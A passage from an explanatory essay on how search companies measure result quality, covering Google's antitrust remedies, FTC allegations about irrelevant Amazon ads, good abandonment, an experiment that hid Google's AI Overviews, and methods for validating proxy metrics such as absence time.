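Mehta decided in September 2025 what Google must do about its monopoly, and entered the final judgment that December. According to the government's summary, Google may no longer require exclusivity in exchange for its payments to companies such as Apple. It can still pay to be the default search engine if these companies can change the default every year. Google must also give qualified competitors some of its search-index and user data, and supply them with search results and text ads for five years. The judgment lasts six years, according to PPC Land's *Google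 files appeal challenging six year search remedies*.

Allcott and colleagues had estimated that access to Google's data on queries and clicks would raise the share of Bing searches that get a click from 23.5% to 24.8%, with little effect on market shares. They call this part of their analysis speculative. They found that experience with Bing mattered much more, and under the judgment, phone makers and browser companies decide whether people get that experience.

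Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome or to ban its payments altogether. He feared that a ban might harm the companies Google pays, but said he would reconsider if competition did not recover. The Justice Department and a group of states have appealed against his refusal to ban the payments. Google has appealed against both the original ruling and the remedies, saying it "prevailed in the marketplace fair and square", according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. At a hearing on 30 October 2026, Mehta expressed concern about the slow preparations for sharing the data and results, according to Koenig (2026), in *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*.

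The 2020 study has come up again in the appeal. Google argues that Mehta defined the market too narrowly, because people can also search for products on Amazon or for hotels on Expedia. The U.S. Department of Justice replies that such sites can't be putting much competitive pressure on Google if it could make its results significantly worse without losing revenue. The department quotes the stronger of Mehta's two statements and leaves out the loss of up to 0.99%.

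An appeals court normally accepts a trial judge's findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong, and the government says that Google has not challenged any of Mehta's findings as clearly wrong. The judges are therefore unlikely to consider whether Mehta misread the size of the effect, as Moulton believes he did. They will hear the case in January 2027, according to *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026).

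## Irrelevant ads in Amazon's product search

In September 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and a group of states sued Amazon, accusing it of illegally maintaining monopolies in online retail. They used its search results as part of their evidence. The FTC alleges that Amazon made its results worse and earned more, whereas Google's revenue fell slightly when its results got worse in the 2020 study.

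The less redacted version of the FTC's *Complaint* (2023), released that November, quotes many of Amazon's internal documents but still omits most of the important figures. The quotations are probably accurate, since Amazon has the originals and could easily expose a mistake. But the FTC's lawyers chose them, often only a few words at a time, and no court has yet decided what they prove.

### Earning from the sale and the click

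Amazon sells its own goods and takes a commission when people buy from other sellers on its site. It also sells places in its search results. The main type of ad, called Sponsored Products, promotes a single product, and the seller pays when a shopper clicks on it. Amazon therefore has two sources of income from a search:

earnings = purchases × earnings per purchase + ad clicks × price per click

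Google earns nothing when someone finds what she needs in the organic results. Amazon earns something if she buys it, so it has an immediate reason to keep those results useful. But the income from extra ads can be larger than the income from the lost sales. Here are some invented figures for 1,000 searches for water bottles, with $3 earned per purchase and 80 cents per click:

| | Purchases | Earned from purchases | Ad clicks | Earned from ads | Total |
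|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few relevant ads | 120 | $360 | 50 | $40 | $400 |
| More ads, some irrelevant | 117 | $351 | 100 | $80 | $431 |

With the extra ads, three more people leave without a bottle and Amazon earns 8% more. Purchases would have to fall to 106, a drop of almost 12%, before the ads lost money. The ads would also lose money if shoppers searched about 7% less out of dissatisfaction, but that decline might take months.

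### "Accept more defects"

According to the FTC, Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, told senior executives in late 2014 "to go big, very big" on advertising. The FTC alleges in its complaint that by 2017 Amazon had turned the top of its results page into "one giant advertisement". Within one year, the share of desktop searches with an ad at the top allegedly more than doubled, and a similar percentage for mobile searches more than quintupled. Fortune (2023) reported the mobile figure as a fivefold rise in the number of ads per search, but the figure in the complaint is a percentage, and its starting point isn't given. A rise from 2% to 10% would matter much less than one from 18% to 90%.

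The FTC accepts that relevant ads can help shoppers. Its main accusation concerns ads with little or no connection to the query. It alleges that Amazon called these ads "defects" and that one executive collected examples and sent them to colleagues. A search for a "Seahawks t-shirt" brought up an ad for a Los Angeles Lakers shirt, and the first sponsored result for "water bottles" was buck urine, which hunters use as a scent. These examples don't show how common such ads were.

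The FTC alleges that about two years after his first instruction, Bezos ordered the advertising team to allow more irrelevant ads, because the ads brought in more money than Amazon lost by making shopping worse. At what the FTC calls a key meeting, he allegedly told executives to "accept more defects". The FTC quotes only these three words, so it's hard to tell whether he set any limits.

The complaint also cites experiments in which Amazon's profits rose even with a higher rate of defects. The public version omits how much defects increased and how many millions of dollars in profit Amazon gained, so readers can't tell whether the effect was trivial or enormous. Senior executives allegedly agreed that they would be "crazy not to" show more ads.

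If these allegations are true, Amazon had apparently measured the harm, at least in the short term, and decided that the money was worth it. Bing's experimenters, by contrast, looked for better metrics once they saw that a bug had raised theirs for a bad reason.

The FTC says Amazon later revised its ad auction to include a "cost of defect". The complaint doesn't give the formula. As an illustration, an irrelevant ad with a bid of one dollar per click and a 3% chance of a click would bring in 3 cents on average. The ad would be worth showing if Amazon set the cost of the defect at 2 cents, but not if it set it at 4 cents.

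The FTC presents this change as a way to make the most money from the auctions. But it could also have reduced the number of irrelevant ads, if the auction had previously ignored the harm they did. The effect depends largely on whether the cost included only the immediate lost sale or also the later purchases that an annoyed shopper would make elsewhere. Amazon's email team had faced the same question when it assigned a monetary value to unsubscribes.

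A guardrail metric would be stricter, because it would block an irrelevant ad no matter how much the seller offered. The FTC alleges that Amazon considered guardrails and consistently rejected them. Senior executives supposedly gave "clear guidance" that concerns such as search relevance should not constrain advertising. The advertising team also gained control of a tool that could set the number of ad slots on the page. One executive allegedly saw this as "a risk of the fox . . . guarding the henhouse". Google's 2019 slides had at least called for separating search from ads.

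GeekWire quotes another passage from the complaint, in which executives acknowledge that it had become "almost impossible" for helpful organic results to beat "barely relevant sponsored content". If that was true across the site, improving the organic ranking would have done little for shoppers, because the best results would still appear below the ads.

Pressure on search allegedly came from Amazon's own product businesses as well as from ads. Amazon had a box of expert recommendations that originally showed products chosen by other websites, such as the New York Times' Wirecutter. After Amazon bought the doorbell company Ring, Ring's staff complained that the box was recommending competitors' products. The head of search objected to anything that appeared to "stack the deck in our favor". The FTC says he lost the argument, and that Amazon excluded some competing products from the box. If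 Amazon sold its own product, it allegedly showed the box only when the experts had recommended that product.

### Fewer purchases and higher prices

The complaint cites several findings about how the ads affected shoppers:

| Measure | Alleged effect | Published size |
|---|---|---|
| Shoppers who bought something | Fewer | "Small" but statistically detectable |
| Abandoned searches | More | None |
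| Ad revenue | "Vastly" outweighed the harm in the short term | None |
| Median price of sponsored products | Higher than that of neighbouring organic results | Redacted |

Public reports about Amazon's engineers describe the fall in purchases as small; the other findings come from internal documents. Amazon has so many shoppers that even a tiny fall can be statistically detectable, so calling the fall "detectable" gives little indication of how large the harm was.

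The Amazon business development team's conclusion about revenue allegedly covered only the short term. Greg Linden remembered that pop-up ads also won A/B tests at Amazon before their long-term harm became clear. Sponsored products might cause delayed harm too, although a sponsored product can be what the shopper wanted, while a pop-up interrupts everyone. The FTC says that Amazon's overall sales kept growing by at least 10% a year and that it wasn't losing meaningful numbers of shoppers, but sales might have grown faster with fewer irrelevant ads.

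The finding on prices comes from a 2018 study by Amazon's economists. Besides the difference in median prices, they allegedly found that some sponsored products cost at least twice as much as the organic result next to them. They also warned that shoppers would find it harder to avoid higher prices as ads filled more of the page. The quoted passages compare neighbouring products, so part of the price gap could reflect the higher quality of the sponsored ones.

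According to the FTC, the economists found that the ads had a "material impact" on the average sales price across the site. This could also make sales revenue misleading. If the ads cut purchases by 2% but raised the average price by 3%, sales revenue would rise by about 1%, and a company that used it to evaluate its ads would see no problem.

The FTC also alleges that sellers raise their prices to cover the cost of advertising. One Amazon executive allegedly wrote that sellers were likely to pass this cost on to customers. The 2018 comparison would largely miss this effect, because the higher price applies whether the shopper finds the product through an ad or an organic result.

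According to the complaint, shoppers are 46 times more likely to click on advertised products than on other products. Amazon offers more than a billion items, and hardly anyone sees most of them in a given search, while advertised products often appear near the top of the page. The figure is therefore better evidence of how much position matters than of how persuasive the ads are. Because position matters so much, sellers feel they have to pay for it.

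### How far down the ads would otherwise rank

Researchers outside Amazon can see its results pages but not its revenue or experiments. *Sponsored is the New Organic* (2024) describes an audit of Amazon search in which almost a third of the results were sponsored. Many pages showed ads before the first organic result.

The researchers judged the ads' relevance by looking for each advertised product among the organic results, scrolling until the results ended or Amazon stopped them. On most pages, the top sponsored products had an average organic rank below 100th place. A large majority didn't appear in the first three pages of organic results. By Amazon's own ranking, the ads were much less relevant than the results they displaced.

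An average can exaggerate the problem if a few products rank extremely low, but the finding about the first three pages doesn't have this weakness. A more serious limitation is that a low-ranked product can still be what the shopper searched for. Some shoppers may prefer the 150th water bottle to the first. The audit therefore supports the claim that ads push down results that Amazon's system ranks higher, but it doesn't show how often Amazon displays products as irrelevant as buck urine.

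The audit also couldn't show whether the ads changed what people bought, because it didn't randomly assign shoppers to different pages. The Android app store experiment did use random assignment, and the extra ads raised revenue but reduced installs. That result makes the FTC's allegation of the same pattern at Amazon more plausible, although installing an app is quite different from buying a shirt.

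### Amazon's defence

Amazon asked the court to dismiss the case in December 2023. The Hill's *Amazon asks federal judge to dismiss the FTC's antitrust lawsuit* quotes Amazon's argument that it matches competitors' discounts, features well-priced deals and delivers quickly to members of Prime, its subscription service. Amazon called these practices "the essence of competition". The quoted argument responds to the FTC's claims about prices and delivery but does not address the alleged defects.

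Amazon defended its search ads in much more detail in 2026, after the FTC sued it again over how it charges advertisers. Amazon wrote that its early organic results favoured products with many reviews, clicks and purchases, which made it hard for new products to get noticed, and that ads helped shoppers find them. For example, when people searched for phone charging cables, the organic results showed cables that had sold well for years, while ads showed portable chargers.

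This is a good argument, and it weakens the 2024 audit, because a useful new product may have a low organic rank simply because it is new. But it justifies ads only for products that suit the search. Amazon could also give new products a better chance in the organic ranking without favouring the sellers who can afford to advertise.

Amazon also says that its ads have become more relevant. It began testing machine-learning models of relevance in 2014 and was using them for all its store ads by 2019. It reports that the conversion rate for individual advertisers rose by more than 24% between 2021 and 2025. It defines this rate as how often a customer buys the advertised product after seeing the ad. It also estimates that shoppers are 58% more likely to see ads for products they might click on or buy than if it chose ads only by the highest bid.

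None of this contradicts the allegation that Bezos demanded more irrelevant ads around 2016, since Amazon itself calls its early software imprecise. The improvement may be real, but Amazon compares its ads with earlier ads or with those a cruder auction would have chosen. A shopper loses out if the ad is worse than the organic result it pushes down, and Amazon gives no figures for that comparison.

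### The dispute over ad prices

In the second lawsuit, the FTC and 22 states accused Amazon in August 2026 of secretly raising the prices that advertisers pay for clicks. Amazon had allegedly told advertisers that the winner of an auction pays about one cent more than the next-highest bid. By 2024, the FTC says, Amazon was charging winners of Sponsored Products auctions their full bid almost 80% of the time. PPC Land reports that the complaint puts this share at only 4% for five weeks in autumn 2020.

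Amazon replies that the average inflation-adjusted price per click stayed flat from 2019 to 2024, while the average winning bid fell by half as relevant ads with lower bids beat irrelevant ads with higher ones. These figures imply that advertisers were paying roughly twice as large a share of their bids by 2024. So the ads may have become more relevant while Amazon kept the savings that lower bids would otherwise have given advertisers.

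The two sides also disagree about whether sellers passed the higher costs on to shoppers. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said they largely did, while Amazon says the FTC itself assumed, in calculating damages, that sellers passed on nothing. The Next Web judged that Amazon had the better argument, given the evidence so far. That judgment concerns the second case. In the first case, the alleged higher prices come from which products the ads promote as well as from sellers' costs.

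### The antitrust trial

Tech Policy Press' *FTC v. Amazon.com* lists the worse search results among Amazon's alleged anticompetitive conduct, but the 2023 complaint mainly uses them as evidence that Amazon has monopoly power. The conduct it calls illegal is punishing sellers who offer lower prices elsewhere and pressuring sellers to use Amazon's warehouses and delivery.

The FTC calls the ability to profit from worse service "a hallmark of monopoly power". Amazon's case is closer to a monopolist's price rise than Google's 2020 study was, because Amazon allegedly made money from making its search worse. But companies without a monopoly can profit from ads too. Amazon compares its ads to the shelf space that other retailers sell. The FTC's argument would be stronger if the agency could show that a shop with strong competitors would have lost too many customers for the extra ads to be profitable.

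In September 2024, Judge John Chun let the federal antitrust claims proceed, dismissed some of the state claims, and decided to consider any remedies separately. The trial is due to begin in late March 2027 (Koenig, 2026, *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*). Amazon wanted a later date because the trial might overlap with California's parallel lawsuit, but the judge refused on 9 October 2026 (Koenig, 2026, *Amazon Can't Push Back FTC Antitrust Trial*).

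Both sides have since tried to narrow the trial. Amazon asked the judge to drop the claims about its delivery business and about Project Nessie, a pricing algorithm (Riley, 2026, *Amazon Seeks To Nix 'Project Nessie' Claims From FTC Suit*). The FTC asked to limit one of Amazon's defences. In late November, each side opposed the other's request (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Says Amazon Can't Cut Delivery From Antitrust Trial*). If the search evidence comes up at trial, the court may learn how many purchases Amazon gave up for its extra ad revenue.

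## Searches that succeed without a click

The FTC treats a rise in abandoned searches as a sign that Amazon's extra ads harmed shoppers. This makes sense for a shop, where people who click nothing usually buy nothing. On a general search engine, an abandoned search may be a success, like Anna's search for 10 kilometres in miles.

More clicks can also mean worse results. A user disappointed by the first result may open the second and then the third, so a poor results page can get three clicks where a good one would have gotten one. A company that rewarded clicks would prefer the poor page, and would give the lowest score to a results page that answered the question without a click.

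Hwang and colleagues at Microsoft asked trained judges to review video recordings of 3,216 search sessions and decide whether each query had succeeded. The judges rated 53.2% of the abandoned queries as successes, so a rule that treated every abandonment as a failure would have been wrong about more than half of them. They rated 6.5% of the clicked queries as failures. The researchers deliberately oversampled difficult sessions, so these are not the rates for ordinary traffic, and the judges could only infer success from what people did.

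This kind of error can change the conclusion drawn from an A/B test. In one of Microsoft's ranking tests, the click measures improved while the estimated number of good abandonments fell. In another, an older click measure got worse while good abandonments rose. Both times, the team investigated further before deciding whether to launch the change.

### Good abandonment in 2008

Three Google researchers, Li, Huffman and Tokuda, introduced the idea of good abandonment in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* (2009). They drew random samples of abandoned queries from Google's logs for one week in autumn 2008. They took 400 queries from computers and 400 from phones for each of the United States and Japan, and 1,000 from each kind of device for China.

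The researchers counted a query as abandoned only if the user neither clicked nor searched again within 24 hours. This excludes people who failed and soon tried again, so good abandonment probably looks more common in their samples than it is among all searches without a click.

The researchers judged each query in two steps. First they looked at the query alone and asked whether an ideal results page could answer it. A request for the weather in New York passed, but "free ringtones" failed because the user presumably wanted a download. They marked ambiguous queries as "maybe". The table combines "yes" and "maybe":

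| Abandoned queries that a results page could have answered | Computers | Phones |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 31.8% | 54.8% |
| China | 23.3% | 49.8% |
| Japan | 19.0% | 32.3% |

These shares are upper limits. The researchers then checked the pages Google actually returned. On average, the page clearly or possibly met the need for 56% of the answerable queries on computers and 70% on phones. So very roughly, one abandoned query in seven on computers and one in three on phones may have succeeded.

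The shares are out of date. Web pages loaded slowly on phones in 2008, which gave people a reason to ask questions they could answer from the results page. In the American phone sample, 43% of the answerable queries were for things like a local address or phone number.

Li and colleagues also admitted that they were guessing what people wanted. One of them had typed "iupui" into his phone while watching a basketball game to find out the name of the university that was playing. The results page showed the name, but the three of them would have classified the query as a search for the university's website. Their general conclusion, that "driving more clicks is not always a success", has held up better than their numbers.

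### An experiment that hid AI Overviews

Google now answers many more questions on its own page. In 2024 it introduced AI Overviews, summaries that a language model writes and that usually appear above the organic results.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the browsing records of 900 American adults from March 2025. People clicked a search result on 8% of their visits to pages with an AI Overview and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 16% of visits to pages without one. Those who left may have found the answer or given up. The queries also differed, since longer queries and questions are more likely to produce an AI Overview. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but they made no claim about cause.

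A randomized experiment can support such a claim. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) built a Chrome extension that could alter Google's results page before the user saw it. In January 2026 they recruited Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and Chrome as their only browser. The extension checked their recent browsing history to exclude people who used their computers mainly for surveys.

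The extension then randomly assigned 1,065 people to three groups for two weeks:

- 396 people saw Google as usual.
- 374 people saw Google without AI Overviews. The extension removed each one and moved the other results up to fill the gap.
- 295 people got AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, for every query.

The researchers revised their paper in June, and PPC Land reported the new figures. Google produced an AI Overview for about 41% of searches. For those searches, the first two groups compare as follows:

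| | AI Overview shown | AI Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Searches with no such click | 73% | 54% |

AI Overviews reduced outbound clicks by 39.8% and increased searches without an outbound click by 34.5% (38% and 33% in the April draft). The two groups behaved alike on searches for which Google produced no AI Overview, as expected if hiding the summaries caused the difference. The effect was smaller across all searches. In the April draft, the group shown AI Overviews averaged 0.52 clicks per search, 19% fewer than the 0.64 averaged by the group with them hidden.

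Nearly all of the effect came from AI Overviews at the very top of the page, where hiding the summary raised clicks by 88%. Hiding one lower down made no measurable difference. This suggests that position matters a lot, but Google chooses where each summary appears, so differences in the kind of question may explain part of the gap.

After the two weeks, the researchers swapped these two groups' treatments for the people who had kept the extension. They got similar results, as they explained on Seufert's podcast *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*.

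### The clicks that disappeared

Liz Reid, Google's head of search, has said that AI mostly cuts "bounce" clicks, according to Search Engine Land's *Google’s Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*. In a bounce click, someone opens a page, grabs a fact and leaves. If Reid is right, people who don't see AI Overviews should make more of these visits than people who do.

Agarwal and Sen checked how often people used the back button to return to the results, how often they left a website within ten seconds without doing anything there, and how long they stayed. PPC Land reports no meaningful difference between the groups on any of the three.

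Nobody can tell which clicks an AI Overview would have prevented, so the researchers compared all the clicks in each group. But the extra clicks made up about 40% of the total on searches where the extension had hidden a summary, so a large difference between them and ordinary clicks should have been visible. If 20% of ordinary clicks and 60% of the extra ones had been bounces, the overall bounce rate without AI Overviews would have been 36%.

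The result counts against Reid's claim, but it doesn't show that users lost anything when they stopped making these visits. Someone who wants the date of the next full moon might spend a minute scrolling through an article to find it. She would look engaged on all three measures, but a one-line answer would have served her better.

### Equal satisfaction

At the end of the experiment, participants rated on five-point scales their overall satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it. The averages were around 4 with or without AI Overviews, and the small differences were well within what chance could produce. Agarwal (2026) concludes in a seminar abstract, *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience*, that AI Overviews divert traffic from publishers "without improving the user experience".

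The survey makes a large benefit unlikely, at least for people at desktop computers over two weeks. It could detect a bad experience, because people in the AI Mode group rated their satisfaction 1.14 points lower than the control group did, even though many of those who disliked it most had probably dropped out. More than 95% of the people in the other two groups noticed no change or weren't sure, so their opinions of AI are unlikely to have affected the comparison.

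The survey could easily have missed a small benefit. Agarwal told Seufert that people might not remember a slight gain in convenience two weeks later. The ratings also covered all of a person's searching, and most searches produced no AI Overview. If each AI Overview improved the rating of its own search by 0.1 points, the overall rating would rise by only about 0.04. Someone who saves twenty seconds a day might give Google the same 4 they would have given it without AI Overviews.

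Satisfaction is also a poor measure of accuracy. A user who believes a wrong summary will stop searching and feel satisfied. Chapekis and colleagues cite an audit of searches about baby care and pregnancy, in which AI Overviews gave inconsistent information and often lacked medical warnings.

The equal ratings are partly good news for Google. People clicked 40% less on the affected searches but felt no worse off. If each lost click had been a failed search, their satisfaction should have dropped. Much of the extra abandonment was therefore probably good for searchers, although publishers lose readers even when searchers find what they need.

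### Google's own evidence

Google describes AI Overviews as a success, citing the number of queries and the quality of clicks. In the blog post *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, Reid (2025) wrote that people were happier and "searching more than ever". She said that total organic clicks had been "relatively stable" over the past year and that Google was sending websites slightly more "quality clicks", which she defined as clicks after which the user doesn't quickly come back.

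Reid gave no figures for any of this. Search Engine Land's *Google says AI is boosting Search. Yes, but…* objected that Google doesn't reveal how many queries lead to a click. Reid also wrote that people with a simple question may be satisfied without clicking. That is true, but it lets Google present a search as a success whether or not the user clicks.

Average click quality can rise without any click getting better. Suppose Google sends 100 clicks to websites, of which 60 lead to long visits (quality clicks) and 40 to short ones. If AI Overviews eliminate 30 of the short visits, the share of quality clicks rises from 60% to 86%, but their number is still 60. Reid claimed that the number of quality clicks also rose slightly, but that could be because more people were searching.

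Reid's claim about total clicks doesn't necessarily conflict with the experiment. She compared one year with the next, while Agarwal and Sen compared people with and without AI Overviews at the same time. If clicks per search fall from 0.64 to 0.52, searches have to rise by 23% to keep total clicks stable. The rise needed was probably smaller when she wrote, because AI Overviews were less common. Chapekis and colleagues had found them on only 18% of searches a few months earlier.

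The participants in the experiment did not make up the lost clicks. According to Agarwal and Sen, those who saw AI Overviews made about 51 outbound clicks each in two weeks, compared with about 60 for those who didn't see them. Most of the difference came from the affected searches.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has pointed to growth in queries in several calls with investors. In October 2025 he attributed faster growth largely to AI Overviews and AI Mode, according to a transcript of Alphabet's *GOOG Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). The following spring he said that people loved these features and were "coming back to Search more" (Pichai, 2026, *Q1 2026 earnings call*). In October 2026 he said that queries were growing at their fastest rate in five years and again credited AI, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*.

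Revenue growth slowed over the same year. Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* (2026) reports that Google's search revenue grew 19% in the first quarter, 17% in the second and 12% in the third. Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said exchange rates were the largest cause of the latest slowdown, but also that AI Mode queries earn less. The Bing bug, by contrast, raised revenue even faster than queries. Nothing in Google's figures suggests that poor answers are driving people to the ads, but we can't tell from them whether the additional searches succeeded.

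Agarwal and Sen found no significant effect of AI Overviews on the number of searches people made, but their experiment is only a weak test of whether AI Overviews make people search more. People with AI Overviews made 98 searches on average, and people without them made about 5 fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 22 fewer to 12 more. AI Overviews could have increased searching by 10% without the researchers detecting it.

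Two weeks may also be too short for people's habits to change. Google had been showing AI Overviews for more than a year and a half when the experiment began. If people had learned to bring more questions to Google during that time, they wouldn't necessarily stop as soon as the summaries disappeared. Google's ad experiments had shown that such changes can take months.

### More questions or more attempts

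Pichai's query figures don't distinguish satisfied people with new questions from dissatisfied people trying again. Other measures should separate the two groups:

| | Satisfied people ask more | Dissatisfied people try again |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | More | More |
| Separate needs | More | About the same |
| Queries per need | The same or fewer | More |
| Rewording soon after an answer | Rare | Common |
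| Visits several months later | More | Fewer |

Growth in semantic user needs, the measure Google adopted after the 2019 dispute, would therefore be better evidence of success than growth in queries, but it would not prove success.

Chatbot-style search makes searches harder to count. In AI Mode, a follow-up message can be a new question, a correction or a thank-you, so Agarwal and Sen counted each conversation as one search. If a company counts every message as a query, its total will rise when people move from ordinary search to conversations, even if they have no more questions than before. Software that groups queries by meaning can also fail to distinguish a curious follow-up from an attempt to repair a bad answer.

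Logs therefore need support from other evidence. Google could ask a random sample of people, immediately after a search, whether they had found what they needed. Its raters could check whether the summaries those people saw were correct, which would identify users who were satisfied but had been misled. Agarwal also suggested to Seufert that Google could let people decide whether to open an AI Overview. The share who chose to open it, and kept doing so, would show demand more directly than logs of searches where everyone sees the summary first.

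The most informative test would hide AI Overviews from a random group of users for many months and track their needs, reworded queries and return visits. Google has already published a shorter test of this kind, in which it removed European news. Agarwal said that Google "must have done that internally" for AI Overviews, with millions of users. Sen said they would be happy to take Google's data into account but had not seen any yet.

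## How replacement metrics are chosen and checked

A test that ran for many months could show whether AI Overviews bring people back to Google. But a company that runs thousands of tests a year can't wait that long for each one, so it needs a metric that gives a reliable answer within a week or two. In the tutorial *Online Evaluation for Effective Web Service Development*, Budylin, Drutsa and colleagues (2018) at the Russian search company Yandex name two qualities such a metric needs. *Directionality* means that the metric moves one way when a change helps users and the other way when a change harms them. *Sensitivity* means that a test can detect the effect of a change if there is one. The tutorial takes these ideas from several earlier papers, including one covered in Shi's (2016) talk, *Data-Driven Metric Development for Online Controlled Experiments*.

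Distinct queries lack directionality, as Bing's ranking bug showed. Sessions per user usually moves in the right direction, but it lacks sensitivity.

### Why return visits need so many users

A common rule of thumb gives the number of people a test needs:

users per group ≈ 16 × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the metric varies from one user to another, and δ is the size of the change that the experimenter wants to detect. With this many users, the test has an 80% chance of finding a real change of that size at the usual 5% threshold. These figures are invented:

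| | Average | Standard deviation | Change to detect | Users per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | 10 | 10 | 0.2% (0.02 sessions) | 4,000,000 |
| Share of a user's searches with a click | 60% | 30 points | 1% (0.6 points) | 40,000 |

In this example, detecting a change in sessions per user takes 100 times as many people. A factor of four comes from some people searching far more often than others. The other factor of 25 comes from the small size of the change, since even a useful improvement barely affects how often people need to look something up.

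Running the test for longer may not help. After one week, a daily user has had seven sessions and a weekly user has had one. After two weeks, they have had fourteen and two. The average number of sessions has doubled, but so has the difference between the two users, so a change of 0.2% is no easier to detect.

Engineers can make a metric more sensitive by limiting how much any one user affects it. For example, Dmitriev and Wu (2016) report in *Measuring Metrics* that counting at most $10 of revenue per user lets a test with the same number of users detect changes that are 30% smaller. They also recommend ratios such as clicks per search, which usually vary less than raw counts.

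A ratio can be misleading, though. When Microsoft's news site MSN moved a group of links from near the bottom of its home page to a higher position, the click rate on those links fell by 40%. Clicks on them rose by 74%, but the number of times people saw them rose by 200% (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017, *A Dirty Dozen*). Total clicks on the page barely changed, and revenue increased because the links MSN moved earned more than the ones that lost clicks. Dmitriev and colleagues recommend always reporting both numbers behind a ratio to catch such cases.

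### Absence time

Dupret and Lalmas (2013), in *Absence time and user engagement*, proposed measuring how long people stay away between visits, because people who like what they find should come back sooner. They tried this on a version of Yahoo! Answers, a website where people answered each other's questions.

Absence time is easy to calculate for someone who has returned, but some people will still be away when the test ends. Dupret and Lalmas dealt with this by using survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Suppose a search engine follows 1,000 visits:

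1. Within a day, 400 of the users return, so 60% are still away.
2. The test then ends for 100 of the remaining 600, because they made their visits on the second-to-last day.
3. Of the other 500, 150 return on the second day, so 70% of them stay away.
4. The estimated share still away after two days is 60% × 70% = 42%.

Leaving out the 100 people would give 39%, which is too low. Assuming that none of them returned on the second day would give 45%, which is too high. Survival analysis uses the fact that they stayed away for at least one day. The experimenter repeats the calculation for the other group and compares the two. The same methods can estimate how the chance of returning depends on what happened during the last visit, such as how many results the user clicked.

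In *On Correlation of Absence Time and Search Effectiveness*, Chakraborty, Radlinski and colleagues tested absence time on 21 search engine experiments. It agreed with human experts in 14 of them. This isn't very impressive, because if the only possible verdicts were "better" and "worse", coin tosses would do at least as well about one time in eleven.

They also found that people tended to come back sooner after sessions with more queries and clicks. Heavy users may account for this, since they search a lot and return often. But someone who has struggled through six queries may also return soon because she still needs an answer. Absence time, like sessions per user, therefore can't distinguish users who return because they were satisfied from those who return because their search failed.

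### Success and time to success

Bing also tried to measure directly whether people found what they wanted. The simplest such measure is the 30-second rule for clicks that Song and colleagues used. Dmitriev and Wu point out that this rule counts good abandonment as failure and works poorly when someone is browsing, for example through new films. They also note that it doesn't specify how to treat a click on a suggested search or an image.

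Speed is another sign of success. Bing explained in its 2013 blog post that if one group selects results more quickly than another, its version is probably better, other things being equal. The obvious measure is time to click, the time from the first query of a session to the first click on a result. Anna would score very well because she opened a link almost at once, but she came back twenty seconds later and took four more minutes to find her shoes.

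*Time to long click* measures how long a user takes to click a result and then stay away from the search engine for at least 30 seconds, not counting those 30 seconds. Shorter visits don't count as long clicks, so a clickbait headline that people abandon quickly no longer improves the score.

Average time to success excludes sessions that never reach a long click. Suppose 80 of every 100 sessions succeed, after an average of 30 seconds. A better ranking then helps ten more difficult sessions succeed, after 90 seconds each. The average rises from 30 seconds to 37, even though more people found what they needed and nobody took longer than before. Experimenters therefore have to read time to success together with the success rate.

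### Yandex's predicted engagement

Yandex tried to get an earlier reading of the future by predicting it. Drutsa, Gusev and Serdyukov (2015), in *Future User Engagement Prediction and Its Application to Improve the Sensitivity of Online Experiments*, reported that this detected the effects of real changes faster, at the same level of statistical significance. Their patent application, *Method of and System for Conducting a Controlled Experiment* (Gusev, Drutsa and Serdyukov, 2017), describes how it works:

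1. Yandex runs an ordinary A/B test for a short period and records what each user does.
2. Software converts each measure, such as sessions, into inputs for a prediction model. These include the total, the figure for each day, the highest and lowest days, the changes from day to day and any regular rhythm. One week of data on sessions alone gives 38 inputs.
3. The model predicts how many sessions each user will have in a later period.
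4. Yandex compares the average prediction in the two groups. It can also add each prediction to the sessions it has already observed and compare the sums.

In the application's example, a user in the control group has two sessions and the model predicts one more, for a total of three. A user in the treatment group has four and the model predicts three more, for a total of seven. The experimenter can analyse these totals as if the test had lasted for both the observed and the predicted periods.

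Predictions can be more sensitive than real counts because they leave out much of the variation caused by events a model can't predict, such as a user going on holiday or starting to plan a wedding. If the predictions had a standard deviation 30% lower than real behaviour and the difference between the groups stayed the same, the test would need only about half as many users (0.7² = 0.49). The gain could be smaller, because the difference between the groups may also shrink.

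The method's weakness is that early behaviour may mean something different in the treatment group. A model will learn that people who search a lot one week usually search a lot the next. But in Bing's test of worse rankings, the people who got the worst results also searched more at first. A model trained on normal behaviour could predict that their searching would rise, even though the extra searches came from frustration and their searching was about to fall.

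Novelty can cause the same mistake. Dmitriev and colleagues describe a test in which Microsoft's Edge browser showed some people a tip about adding a favourite website to their new-tab page. Over four weeks, clicks on these favourites rose by 2.07%. Nearly all of the gain came from the visit on which people saw the tip, with no significant change in later visits. A forecast based on the first day would have wrongly predicted a lasting benefit.

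### Testing a metric on past experiments

A company can check a metric by applying it to old experiments that it already knows were good or bad for users. Dmitriev and Wu describe a collection of such experiments that Bing built. To label each one, a panel of experts and the experiment's owner looked at user studies and feedback as well as the existing metrics. If they had relied on the existing metrics alone, a new metric could have scored well only by agreeing with them. The panel also couldn't assume that every change Bing had launched was good, because Bing launched some changes only to prepare for others.

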